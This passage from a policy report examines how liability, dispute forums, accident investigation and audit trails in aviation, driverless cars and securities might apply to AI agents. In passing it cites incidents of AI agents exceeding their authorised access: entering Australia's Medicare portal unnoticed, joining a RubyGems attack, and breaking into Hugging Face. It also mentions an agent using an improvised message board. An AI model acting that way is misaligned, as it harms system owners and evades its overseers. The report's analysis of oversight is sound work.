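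Only natural persons can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, but not for property used exclusively for professional purposes or data used for professional purposes. The directive doesn't cover the clinic's €4,800 because it is a business's financial loss.

A patient who caught an infection from the gloves would have to prove the harm, a defect in the agent and a causal link between them. The directive helps in several ways:

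- If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.
- If the vendor fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume a defect. It must do the same if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
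- If the product is defective and the harm is of a kind that typically results from such a defect, the court must presume causation.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, causation or both, provided the patient shows that they are likely.

The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions. It also cannot be penalised for failing to disclose a log it never kept, because it must disclose only evidence at its disposal. Without a log, the patient would depend on the last presumption and would have to persuade the court with other evidence that a defect was likely.

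The court would still have to decide whether the agent was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A purchasing agent marketed to hospitals should perhaps check a claim of sterility, whereas buyers might expect less from a general shopping assistant. The comparison service's operator has another possible defence. According to the directive's recitals, information is not a product, so the operator could argue that it supplied false information rather than defective software. The patient would reply that the software was defective because it presented a stranger's claim as a fact. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish false information from defective software.

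Vendors cannot use a contract to exclude this liability. The glove vendor also couldn't reduce what it owed the patient by showing that the clinic's negligence had contributed to the harm, although it might recover part of the money from the clinic afterwards. An agent already on the market before 9 December stays under the older rules, but under the recitals, a product counts as new if an update substantially modifies it. If the software changes every few weeks, the parties may well dispute which version caused the harm and which law applies.

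In 2022, the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume a causal link in some cases. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims outside the product rules, including the clinic's claim for financial loss, remain under national law.

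### The right to an explanation

European data protection law lets individuals ask for the reasons for an automated decision without proving harm. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A formula or a detailed description of every computational step would not be enough, but telling her how different personal data would have changed the result could be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

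Rerunning an agent's decision with one fact changed would come closer to the explanation the court described than a paragraph that a model writes afterwards. The right to an explanation applies to solely automated decisions that use someone's personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects. The person can also ask for human intervention and contest the decision. In the earlier *SCHUFA* case (2023), the court held that a credit agency makes such a decision itself if a lender relies heavily on its score. Someone harmed by a chain of agents could therefore sometimes demand an explanation from a company further up the chain.

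Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies to most high-risk uses listed in Annex III, but only when a decision significantly affects a person's health, safety or fundamental rights. It would cover a patient whom an emergency triage system sent to the back of the queue, but not a clinic that bought the wrong gloves. The right depends on the Act's high-risk classification, so postponing those rules until December 2027 probably delays the right in practice too.

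### Faster forums

The clinic could use a small claims court. If the merchant is in another EU country, the European Small Claims Procedure covers disputes of up to €5,000, and businesses can use it. The parties mostly argue in writing on standard forms and don't need a lawyer. The defendant has 30 days to reply, and the court should then give judgment, ask for more evidence or hold a hearing within another 30 days. This procedure suits a dispute about what the merchant's listing said better than one about an agent's behaviour, because a judge who is trying to keep costs low won't order 100 reruns of a purchasing agent.

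Online dispute forums work only if the other party has to take part. The EU closed its online dispute platform for consumers in July 2025. When proposing the closure, the Commission found that traders responded positively to only about 2% of complaints, which left around 200 cases a year for dispute bodies across the EU. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada, can make enforceable orders, so a defendant who ignores a claim risks losing by default. Its small claims limit is 5,000 Canadian dollars, which is less than the price of the gloves.

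In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely on documents. Both sides must agree to use it. The software summarises their arguments, lets them correct the summaries and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator reviews the draft and then issues the award. The association forecast that the system would save time and money, but there appears to be no published independent test of whether its decisions are as accurate as those of human arbitrators working alone. The human review is a sensible safeguard, though a busy arbitrator could start approving drafts too readily.

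Card disputes are also becoming more automated. In April, Visa (2026) announced six new or improved dispute tools that use AI and other technology to cut administrative costs and fraud losses. Lower costs would make small claims more worth pursuing, but they wouldn't be evidence that the right party wins.

Escrow would avoid some disputes. A third party would hold the €4,800 until a nurse had opened the box, and return it if the gloves didn't match the agreed description, which would have to include the word "sterile". This is probably the best protection for the clinic, because it relies on inspecting the gloves rather than reconstructing the agent's reasoning. The merchant would wait longer for its money and the escrow service would charge a fee, so escrow makes more sense for large or unusual orders than for weekly supplies.

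Payments on a blockchain can be much harder to reverse. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay instantly in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value. The protocol has no chargebacks. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, but they usually do this for courts and police, and a dissatisfied buyer has no right to demand a freeze. An agent that chose x402 because it was cheaper could give up the rights the clinic would have had with a card payment, without anyone noticing, so a mandate should restrict the methods of payment as well as the amount.

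On-chain dispute schemes are an attempt to fill this gap. Kleros, for example, draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its tokens, and rewards those who vote with the majority. In Mexico, an arbitrator built a Kleros decision into an award in a rental dispute, and a court enforced the award in 2021. A court can therefore accept the result, at least when a human arbitrator adopts it. But enforcement is weak evidence that the decision was accurate, because jurors have a reason to guess what other jurors will think.

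Votes weighted by wealth are riskier. In March 2025, Polymarket, a betting site, used a token-based vote to settle a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. The result was "yes", although the countries had not made the agreement, and one large holder reportedly controlled about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket called the outcome wrong but refused refunds. People dispute whether the cause was manipulation or carelessness, but either would worry a clinic with €4,800 at stake.

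A dispute process needs to be fast when delay would make its decision useless, and careful when a mistake would be hard to undo. As a compromise, adjudicators in Britain's construction industry normally decide disputes within 28 days, and the parties must comply unless a court or arbitrator later reaches a different result. The same approach could work for agents' purchases. A quick decision might return the clinic's money, while the merchant could reopen the case if the operator later produced the web page. The approach would be a poor way to decide whether someone should lose a job or a licence, because a person who won an appeal a year later would still have spent that year without it.

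### People with no contract

Most of these forums are closed to people outside the transaction. The infected patient can't file a chargeback on the clinic's card, and an arbitration clause between the clinic and its vendor usually gives her no right to start a case, so she would normally have to go to court.

Someone harmed by a stranger's agent may first need to find out whom to sue. English courts can make a Norwich Pharmacal order, named after a 1974 case, which requires anyone involved in wrongdoing, even innocently, to identify the wrongdoer. In the United States, a claimant can often sue an unnamed defendant and then ask the court for permission to demand records from a company that knows the name. If an agent overwhelmed a website's server, the owner could use either route against a hosting company or model vendor. Both routes depend on the company still having the records, and both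 require lawyers, so they are realistic only for serious harm.

Large companies have less trouble getting a hearing. In March 2026 a federal court ordered a preliminary halt to Perplexity's shopping agent, which had been logging into customers' Amazon accounts with their permission. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), the court found the customers' permission insufficient because Amazon had not authorised the agent's access. Perplexity appealed. The case shows that a company can challenge an agent it did not hire, though Amazon had its own logs, a large legal department and a federal hacking law that covered its complaint.

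A small business outside the contract has the weakest position. If an agent books all of a restaurant's tables for one evening and nobody comes, the restaurant can't request a chargeback or bring a product liability claim for its lost income, and it may not know who sent the agent. A rule could help by requiring companies whose agents deal with outsiders to publish a contact, preserve the relevant records when someone complains and accept a quick decision on small claims. The restaurant would still have to link the bookings to a particular agent, which it could do if the booking site recorded each agent's identity and agreed to share the record.

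## How aviation and driverless cars handle accountability

In aviation and on the roads, lawmakers and regulators decided before accidents happened how to identify the vehicle, what to record, who would investigate and what consequences could follow. If a driverless car hits a restaurant, for example, the owner can read its number plate, and the company that runs the car normally has to report the crash to a federal regulator. AI agents have few such arrangements, and a restaurant owner may never learn who sent an unknown agent that booked tables. People who want similar arrangements for agents often point to aviation.

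### Registration and recorders

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty behind international civil aviation, an aircraft has the nationality of the country that registers it, and only one country can validly register it at a time. The aircraft carries its registration mark on the outside, and in the United States anyone who reads the mark can normally look up the owner in a public registry kept by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. Aviation has straw principals too, since the owner on file may be a bank that holds the aircraft in trust for somebody else.

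An aircraft's registration also identifies its type. When part of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 blew off in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 jets of that model within a day. Alaska Airlines and United then found problems with the same part on other aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

Airliners carry two recorders. The flight data recorder keeps the last 25 hours of measurements such as altitude, airspeed and the position of the controls. A modern American airliner records at least 88 of these measurements. The cockpit voice recorder stores radio calls, the pilots' conversation and background noise such as clicks and hums. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) explains that these noises help investigators work out engine speed and the timing of system failures, while the voices show what the pilots understood. The voice recording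 therefore gives investigators evidence of why the crew flew the aircraft as they did.

Pilots accept constant voice recording in the cockpit partly because the law limits how the recordings can be used. The FAA may not use them to fine pilots or take away their licences, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, publishes transcripts but not the audio.

### The Alaska Airlines door plug

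On 5 January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew off Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 just after it left Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely back at Portland and nobody died.

A cockpit voice recorder starts when the aircraft has power and, once full, records over its oldest audio. The one on this flight held two hours. Nobody pulled its circuit breaker after the landing, so it kept recording, and by the time anyone tried to save the audio, it had recorded over the entire flight.

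A cockpit voice recorder records over its oldest audio, so it preserves evidence most reliably in severe accidents. A crash usually cuts the power and stops the recorder, but after a safe landing it keeps running until someone switches it off. Evidence from near misses is even more likely to be lost, because people may not realize for hours that there is anything to save. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet lined up to land on a San Francisco taxiway and descended to 100 feet, passing over two waiting aircraft before it climbed away. The airline's officials learned how serious this was only after the audio had been recorded over, so investigators had no direct evidence of what the pilots thought they were looking at.

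Boeing's records had gaps as well. NTSB investigators concluded that four bolts meant to hold the plug were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and closed it again, but Boeing could find no document recording this, and it had overwritten the security video. The investigators relied instead on the bolt holes, which lacked the damage that bolts would have caused as the plug tore free, and on a photograph in Boeing employees' text messages that showed the plug without its bolts. Physical evidence can partly make up for a missing log. The clinic's glove order left no such evidence, since the gloves would be the same whatever the agent had read.

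The NTSB had asked for 25-hour voice recorders in October 2018, after the Air Canada incident, and listed 14 earlier cases of lost audio. At least 14 more cases followed. Europe required 25-hour recorders on large new aircraft from 2021, but the FAA didn't propose its own rule until December 2023, a month before the Alaska accident. Congress put the requirement into law in May 2024, and the FAA issued its final rule in February 2026.

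The FAA's proposal covered only new aircraft. Congress also required airlines to refit their existing airliners by 16 May 2030, according to the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*. The accident may have contributed to that requirement. The last refits could still come more than eleven years after the NTSB's request, even though the FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder for a new aircraft costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one. The NTSB can only recommend changes, which the FAA or Congress must then make.

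### Investigation without blame

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international rules for accident investigation in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Investigations under Annex 13 are meant only to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation. Each country where the aircraft was registered, designed or built, or where its operator is based, may send a representative. Investigators should publish a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to finish within a year.

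A "no blame" investigation can still examine conduct. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the door-plug accident was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Regulators, prosecutors and injured passengers can all act on the same accident, but they have to make their own cases. The NTSB's report on the accident, *Aviation Investigation Report AIR-25-04* (2025), makes 11 new recommendations to the FAA and eight to Boeing. It also calls for better airline procedures to save cockpit audio, which could be as simple as a checklist item about the circuit breaker.

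American law limits how accident investigations can be used in lawsuits. Section 1154 of title 49 of the United States Code bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. NTSB regulations don't apply this ban to the investigators' factual reports, so a passenger's lawyer can show a jury the measurements and photographs, but not the Board's opinion of what caused the accident. The Board's staff may testify about facts they observed, but not about who was at fault.

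The arrangement keeps investigators from becoming expert witnesses in every lawsuit and gives companies less reason to fight over each sentence of a report. But it favors companies over claimants. The NTSB invites manufacturers and airlines to take part in investigations because it needs their engineers, and it excludes lawyers and claimants' representatives. Boeing can therefore follow an inquiry from the inside, while injured passengers have to wait for the published documents.

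### Reports that pilots volunteer

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake on the same approach and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) passes on that kind of warning. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin attendant sends in an account of something that went wrong. Analysts may call the person for details. They then remove names and other identifying information, and add the account to a public database.

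The FAA began such a programme in 1975 but soon decided that people would report more freely to somebody else. NASA, the American space agency, has run it since 1976. NASA has aviation experts but cannot punish pilots.

The FAA may not use these reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns about a violation in some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but a report can spare the pilot the penalty. The FAA waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent and didn't show a lack of competence, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. A pilot who strays into restricted airspace by mistake therefore has a good reason to report it promptly.

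Voluntary reports are good for discovering that a problem exists, and the United crew's experience would have been very useful to TWA. But such reports can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people don't report.

### Crash reports for automated cars

A driverless car has a number plate and a vehicle identification number, and in California its operator also needs state permits. The main federal reporting rule is the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. It has been in force since 16 June 2025 and applies to manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names. The order distinguishes automated driving systems, which are designed to do all the driving in at least some conditions, from Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver remains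 fully engaged, and treats the two differently.

A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, with these deadlines:

| Most serious result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist struck, or an air bag deployed | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
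| Other property damage above $1,000, and some cases below it | 15th of the following month | No report |

The deadline runs from when the company has "notice", which under the order can come from a customer complaint, a newspaper article or a lawsuit, whether or not the company has verified the facts. Under this rule, OpenAI could not have spent weeks "validating" before it sent a first report about the Medicare portal. A company that reports late risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, so one report 30 days late could cost about $836,000.

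Until 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA had a fair reason to relax that deadline. According to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the limit forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's own follow-up often didn't begin for several days. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* objects to a different change, which ended the requirement to report Level 2 crashes in which the most serious result is a tow-away. Millions of cars on the road have Level 2 systems, so the change could hide a pattern of minor failures that precedes a major one.

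NHTSA publishes most of what companies send, and its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes the limits of the data. A manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far they travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. A register of AI incidents would have the same problem if it counted harmful actions but not the total number of tasks agents performed.

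The order also requires a report only if there is a physical impact, although the driverless car need not be the one that hits anything. In July 2026, NHTSA warned developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) says the agency had documented cars blocking ambulances and driving into active emergency scenes. If a car delays an ambulance without any impact, the order doesn't require a report. NHTSA can consider information about such incidents, but somebody else has to notice them first.

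### What Cruise showed and what it left out

Cruise was a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

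Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its response. According to the findings Cruise published, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole incident and let the "video speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly or in full. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) quotes the law firm's conclusion that employees "remained silent" instead of explaining what the officials had probably missed.

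California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave a different account in its *Order of Suspension* (2023), which says the footage its staff saw ended when the car first stopped and that Cruise mentioned no further movement. The law firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed over 200,000 documents, but Cruise was paying it. Both accounts may be honest if the connection failed just after the footage showed the car stopping. More importantly, they agree that nobody from Cruise told the DMV about the dragging.

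Cruise's written report to NHTSA is harder to excuse. The form required a description of events before, during and after the crash, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The report Cruise filed on the afternoon of 3 October left out the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but didn't correct the report, even in another report ten days after the crash.

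The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency, which a DMV spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) was NHTSA. The DMV asked Cruise for the complete video, received it on 13 October, and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

| When | What followed |
|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | Cruise lost its driverless permits in California, stopped driving nationwide and recalled its cars |
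| By January 2024 | The chief executive had left, and so had nine people Cruise linked to its poor response |
| June 2024 | California's Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA fined it $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Cruise admitted filing a false record and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine |

The California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise the maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). NHTSA also fined the company, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks its promises within three years. The pedestrian received an $8 million settlement, and the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist's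 *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024).

The three government fines come to about $2.1 million, a small amount for a company of that size. Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise much more, because it couldn't carry passengers without them. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, but it cited cost and competition, so the accident was at most one of the reasons.

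### When only the operator has the record

When a woman was trapped under a driverless car, firefighters and bystanders could see her there, but the clearest record of how it happened came from the car's own cameras. Most evidence about what AI agents do likewise comes from the systems being investigated.

No one has suggested that the Cruise video was altered. A hash chain over every frame would have been valid, and the DMV would still have left the meeting without knowing about the dragging. A hash chain doesn't prevent a company from showing only part of a genuine record or leaving the important part out of its summary.

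Three other things helped. NHTSA had a copy of the video, which is much better than a screening because officials can replay it without the company present. NHTSA and the DMV also talked to each other, which revealed that they knew different things. Finally, the form had a specific question about events after the crash. If it had only requested "a description of the incident", Cruise's lawyers could have argued that the report was complete.

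The wording of a recording rule can leave a similar gap. California requires an autonomous car to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. The dragging came after the collision, so a recorder that met only this minimum might have missed it. Similarly, if a purchasing agent's log stops when the order goes through, it would not show whether the agent later received and ignored a message from the merchant about sterility.

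The Cruise case gives a reason to doubt NHTSA's latest amendment. When several companies are responsible for a vehicle or its equipment, only one now has to report a crash, unless another has materially different information. NHTSA found that duplicate reports added little and sometimes caused confusion. That may be true of most crashes, but a second account is most useful when the first is misleading, and an operator can't easily know that its information differs from a report it hasn't read. For agents that work through several companies, a better rule would require a short report from each. In the glove case, the vendor might report an order within the spending limit, and the clinic would learn what to ask only if the comparison service also reported that it had relayed an unverified claim.

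An agent's operator also has less to lose than Cruise did, because it usually needs no permit that a regulator could suspend overnight. The nearest equivalent would be a card network or large platform refusing to deal with the operator's agents, but those companies would be protecting their own businesses and might not act to protect anyone else.

### Who wants an aviation model for AI

Proposals to copy aviation's safety practices are older than today's agents. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the NTSB. A year later, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* that robots should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. METR's call for root cause investigations after the Hugging Face breach is similar.

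A commentary in SC Media attributes safety in aviation and cars to certification, investigation and liability, which together made failures expensive for companies and their leaders. It recommends that AI vendors and deployers be liable for foreseeable failures, that agents keep tamper-evident logs, and that operators be able to revoke an agent's access. The proposals are sensible, but the commentary leaves out protected reporting of the kind ASRS provides.

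Sceptics tend to doubt that some parts of the model will work in other fields, but not all of it. In *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016), Carl Macrae, who studies safety in organisations, argued that health services had copied incident reporting from aviation and collected huge numbers of reports, but neglected the investigation that made reporting useful to airlines. An AI incident database could easily have the same problem.

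In *Crashworthy Code* (2019), the legal scholar Bryan Choi argues that complex software will always contain errors, so courts shouldn't make liability depend on finding the faulty line. Car makers already have a duty to design vehicles that protect people in a crash, and he would apply a similar duty to software. In the clinic's case, a court would ask whether the vendor had limited the damage from a bad order, for instance by holding payment until delivery, even if nobody could explain the agent's choice. This approach needs less evidence than an NTSB investigation, but engineers would learn less about the cause.

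### What carries over to agents

Aircraft registration carries over only partly to AI agents. An aircraft is a single object in one place, whereas a vendor can copy or delete an agent in moments, and the agent's work may be spread across several companies. A register could list the principal and the software release, as aviation lists the owner and the type, but it would need constant updating to list every instance. Linking agents to a release may even work better than linking aircraft to a type, because a developer that hosts a faulty model could withdraw it everywhere within minutes, without sending a mechanic to inspect 171 jets. The developer couldn't do that with an open-weight model that other people had downloaded.

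The flight recorder is also harder to copy for AI agents. An airline can't redesign its recorders on its own, because regulators set standards for the hardware and its contents. An agent's log is produced by software that the vendor writes and can change in the next update. A logging gate run by another company would be closer to a flight recorder.

Agents' failures also often go unnoticed. A missing airliner starts a search within hours, but nobody in the Australian government noticed an agent inside the Medicare portal. A rule triggered by an accident, like NHTSA's order, would therefore miss many cases, so somebody has to look for harmful actions that nobody has complained about. Pilots also have a strong personal reason to report faults because they share their passengers' danger, whereas an engineer who runs a purchasing agent is in no danger from what it buys.

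Keeping records for a fixed period should work well for AI agents too, as long as the period is long enough for people to notice the harm. A two-hour recording was enough for a crash but not for the Air Canada near miss. Australia learned about the Medicare intrusion 84 days after it happened, and the public learned about OpenAI's part in the RubyGems attack after about four months. A 30-day limit would have been too short for both cases, but the six months that the EU will require for high-risk systems would have been enough.

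Investigators of AI incidents should also have independent access to evidence, as air accident investigators do. After an American air accident, the voice recorder goes to an NTSB laboratory, and the airline doesn't choose which minutes the investigators hear. A public investigator with the power to demand records would not have to begin with transcripts the developer picked, as METR and Redwood did with OpenAI's. Annex 13 also offers a way to handle incidents that cross borders. Under its rules, Australia would have led the inquiry into the Medicare intrusion because the harm occurred there, and the United States could have joined because the developer is American. The rules would be harder to apply if one agent entered systems in thirty countries at once.

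Protected reporting is probably the easiest part of aviation's system to copy, since it requires no change to the agents. Somebody who saw an agent using an improvised message board could report it to a body with technical staff and no power to punish, as pilots report incidents to NASA. Anonymity would be harder to preserve, because thousands of crews fly the same routes in the same types of aircraft, whereas only a handful of people may have watched a particular laboratory test. Removing names from reports would therefore not be enough, and the law would also have to protect the people who file them from dismissal.

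Computer break-ins are often crimes, which also complicates investigation. In American aviation, the NTSB must hand the lead to the FBI when the Attorney General, after consulting the Board's chair, decides that an intentional criminal act may have caused an accident. Breaking into Hugging Face would be a crime if a person had done it on purpose. If a safety board for agents followed the aviation rule, it could lose the lead on its most important cases in the first week, while prosecutors decided whether anyone at the developer had intended the break-in.

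## How securities markets, nuclear power and medicines handle accountability

Trading software resembles an AI purchasing agent more closely than aircraft or cars do. It spends other people's money, often through several companies, and its mistakes can look like ordinary orders, whereas aircraft, cars and most of their accidents are visible. Nuclear power and medicines have less in common with AI agents, but both industries have had to deal with losses too large for one company to pay and with harms that nobody connects to their cause. The same four questions apply to each industry: how outsiders identify the actor, what record exists, who investigates, and what consequences follow.

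### Who is trading

When the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, other banks and regulators struggled to work out which of its many companies owed money to whom. Governments responded by backing the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for organisations that take part in financial transactions. A public database lists each holder's name, address and, if the holder reports them, parent companies. Since 2018, European rules have generally barred investment firms from trading for a client that is eligible for a code but doesn't have one.

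A similar rule for agents would let the glove merchant look up the clinic. The rule wouldn't expose a straw principal, because a shell company can get a code too. The database also defines a holder's parent as a company that includes the holder in its accounts, so it may not show who really controls the holder.

A European investment firm must also tell regulators in its trading reports which person or algorithm decided to trade and which one carried out the trade. If a share price jumps, a regulator can ask the firm about one particular program.

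### Firms answer for their algorithms

Firms remain responsible for what an algorithm does, even when the algorithm can be identified. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted a rule requiring brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that block orders above set limits and orders that look like errors. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

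On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large trading firm, began using new software that a technician had failed to copy to one of eight servers, where an obsolete function was still installed. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Before trading began, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

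The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule. It didn't have to show that anyone at Knight knew what the software was doing, only that the firm's controls were inadequate. This test is much simpler than the argument about knowledge in LASST's suit against OpenAI. A comparable rule for purchasing agents would hold the glove vendor responsible for a missing check on product claims, even if nobody could explain the order.

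### Reconstructing the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, prices in American markets fell by more than 5% in minutes and soon recovered, according to the preliminary report by the CFTC and SEC (2010). The CFTC regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date.

The final report blamed a large investor's attempt to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the investor's algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm's target for the next would be 900. If they then began passing contracts rapidly among themselves and volume rose to 50,000, its target would rise to 4,500, however far the price had fallen. The investor had set no price condition, much as a clinic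 might leave the word "sterile" out of a mandate.

Regulators published the final report on 30 September 2010, 147 days after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, said that dozens of specialists had needed four months to gather and process the data for a few hours of trading (ThinkAdvisor, *SEC Approves National Market System to Better Track Trades*, 2012).

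Even then they had missed the activity of Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. In 2015, American prosecutors charged him with manipulating the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash. He had placed large orders that he intended to cancel, which is known as spoofing, and he pleaded guilty the following year. Economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

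### One record for the whole market

The SEC decided in 2012 that exchanges and brokers should send data to a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). In its explanation of the rule, the SEC (2012) judged market data by its accuracy, completeness, accessibility and timeliness. Nian and colleagues do not include accessibility or timeliness among the five properties they require of an agent's log, but problems with both were a large part of the difficulty in 2010, when investigators had to assemble data from many separate sources.

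Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 10,000 shares. The CAT follows the order like this:

1. The fund's broker records the order, the time and a code for the customer.
2. The broker sends 6,000 shares of the order to an exchange and 4,000 to another broker. The sender and the receiver each report the handoff, using an identifier they share.
3. Every firm also reports any changes, cancellations and completed trades, normally by the next morning.
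4. The database matches the shared identifiers, one handoff at a time, and gives the whole chain a single order number.

The SEC first proposed that every firm use the same identifier throughout an order's life. It dropped this requirement and allowed the database to link the reports afterwards. Companies in a delegation chain could also have their records linked afterwards, since each pair would need to share an identifier only for its own handoff.

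The CAT includes cancelled orders, so regulators can use it to look for spoofing, but it doesn't record why an algorithm placed an order. It covers shares and options but not futures, so it would have missed both the E-mini sale and Sarao's orders. These were the two most suspicious activities on the day of the 2010 flash crash, which was a major reason for building the CAT.

### What the audit trail costs

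Exchanges reported that the CAT was fully working in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash. The SEC estimated in 2016 that it would cost $55.8 million a year, but the initial 2025 budget was over $248 million, according to the agency's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Cuts reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million.

One reason was that the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, while the plan had assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year. Dividing the 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives about $1.60 per million events, not counting what brokers spend preparing their reports. The dispute has mostly been about who should pay for so many records.

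In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the funding arrangement but did not strike down the database itself. According to InvestmentNews' *Court strikes down SEC CAT funding plan, puts broker-dealer costs under fire*, the SEC had not explained why exchanges could pass all their costs to brokers, and it had relied on the outdated 2016 estimate. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, the SEC then approved a two-year model that splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. The American Securities Association and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, have challenged that model too.

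Privacy is the other objection. A lawsuit in Texas accused the SEC of "dystopian surveillance", according to InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback*, and a trade group argued that collecting personal details violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The SEC gradually removed those details, and since January 2026 the CAT has not had to collect customers' names. Regulators can still follow one customer's code across brokers, but to learn the name they must ask a broker, which has ten business days to reply under the main request system. That delay seems reasonable for an investigation into past trading but would be too long for stopping an agent in the middle of an attack.

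On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress. Katten's *Letting The CAT In* (2026) explains that firms would report substantially the same information as they do now, and that fees on exchanges would recover the cost, so investors would probably still pay part of it. The current system will stay in place during the public comment period. Only regulators may use the data, so investors who lose money in a crash can't use it in a lawsuit.

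### Who pays for a nuclear accident

The operator of an American nuclear reactor is easy to identify because it must hold a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC stations inspectors at each plant and requires operators to report emergencies within an hour. It can also order a shutdown, as it did in 1987 at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty.

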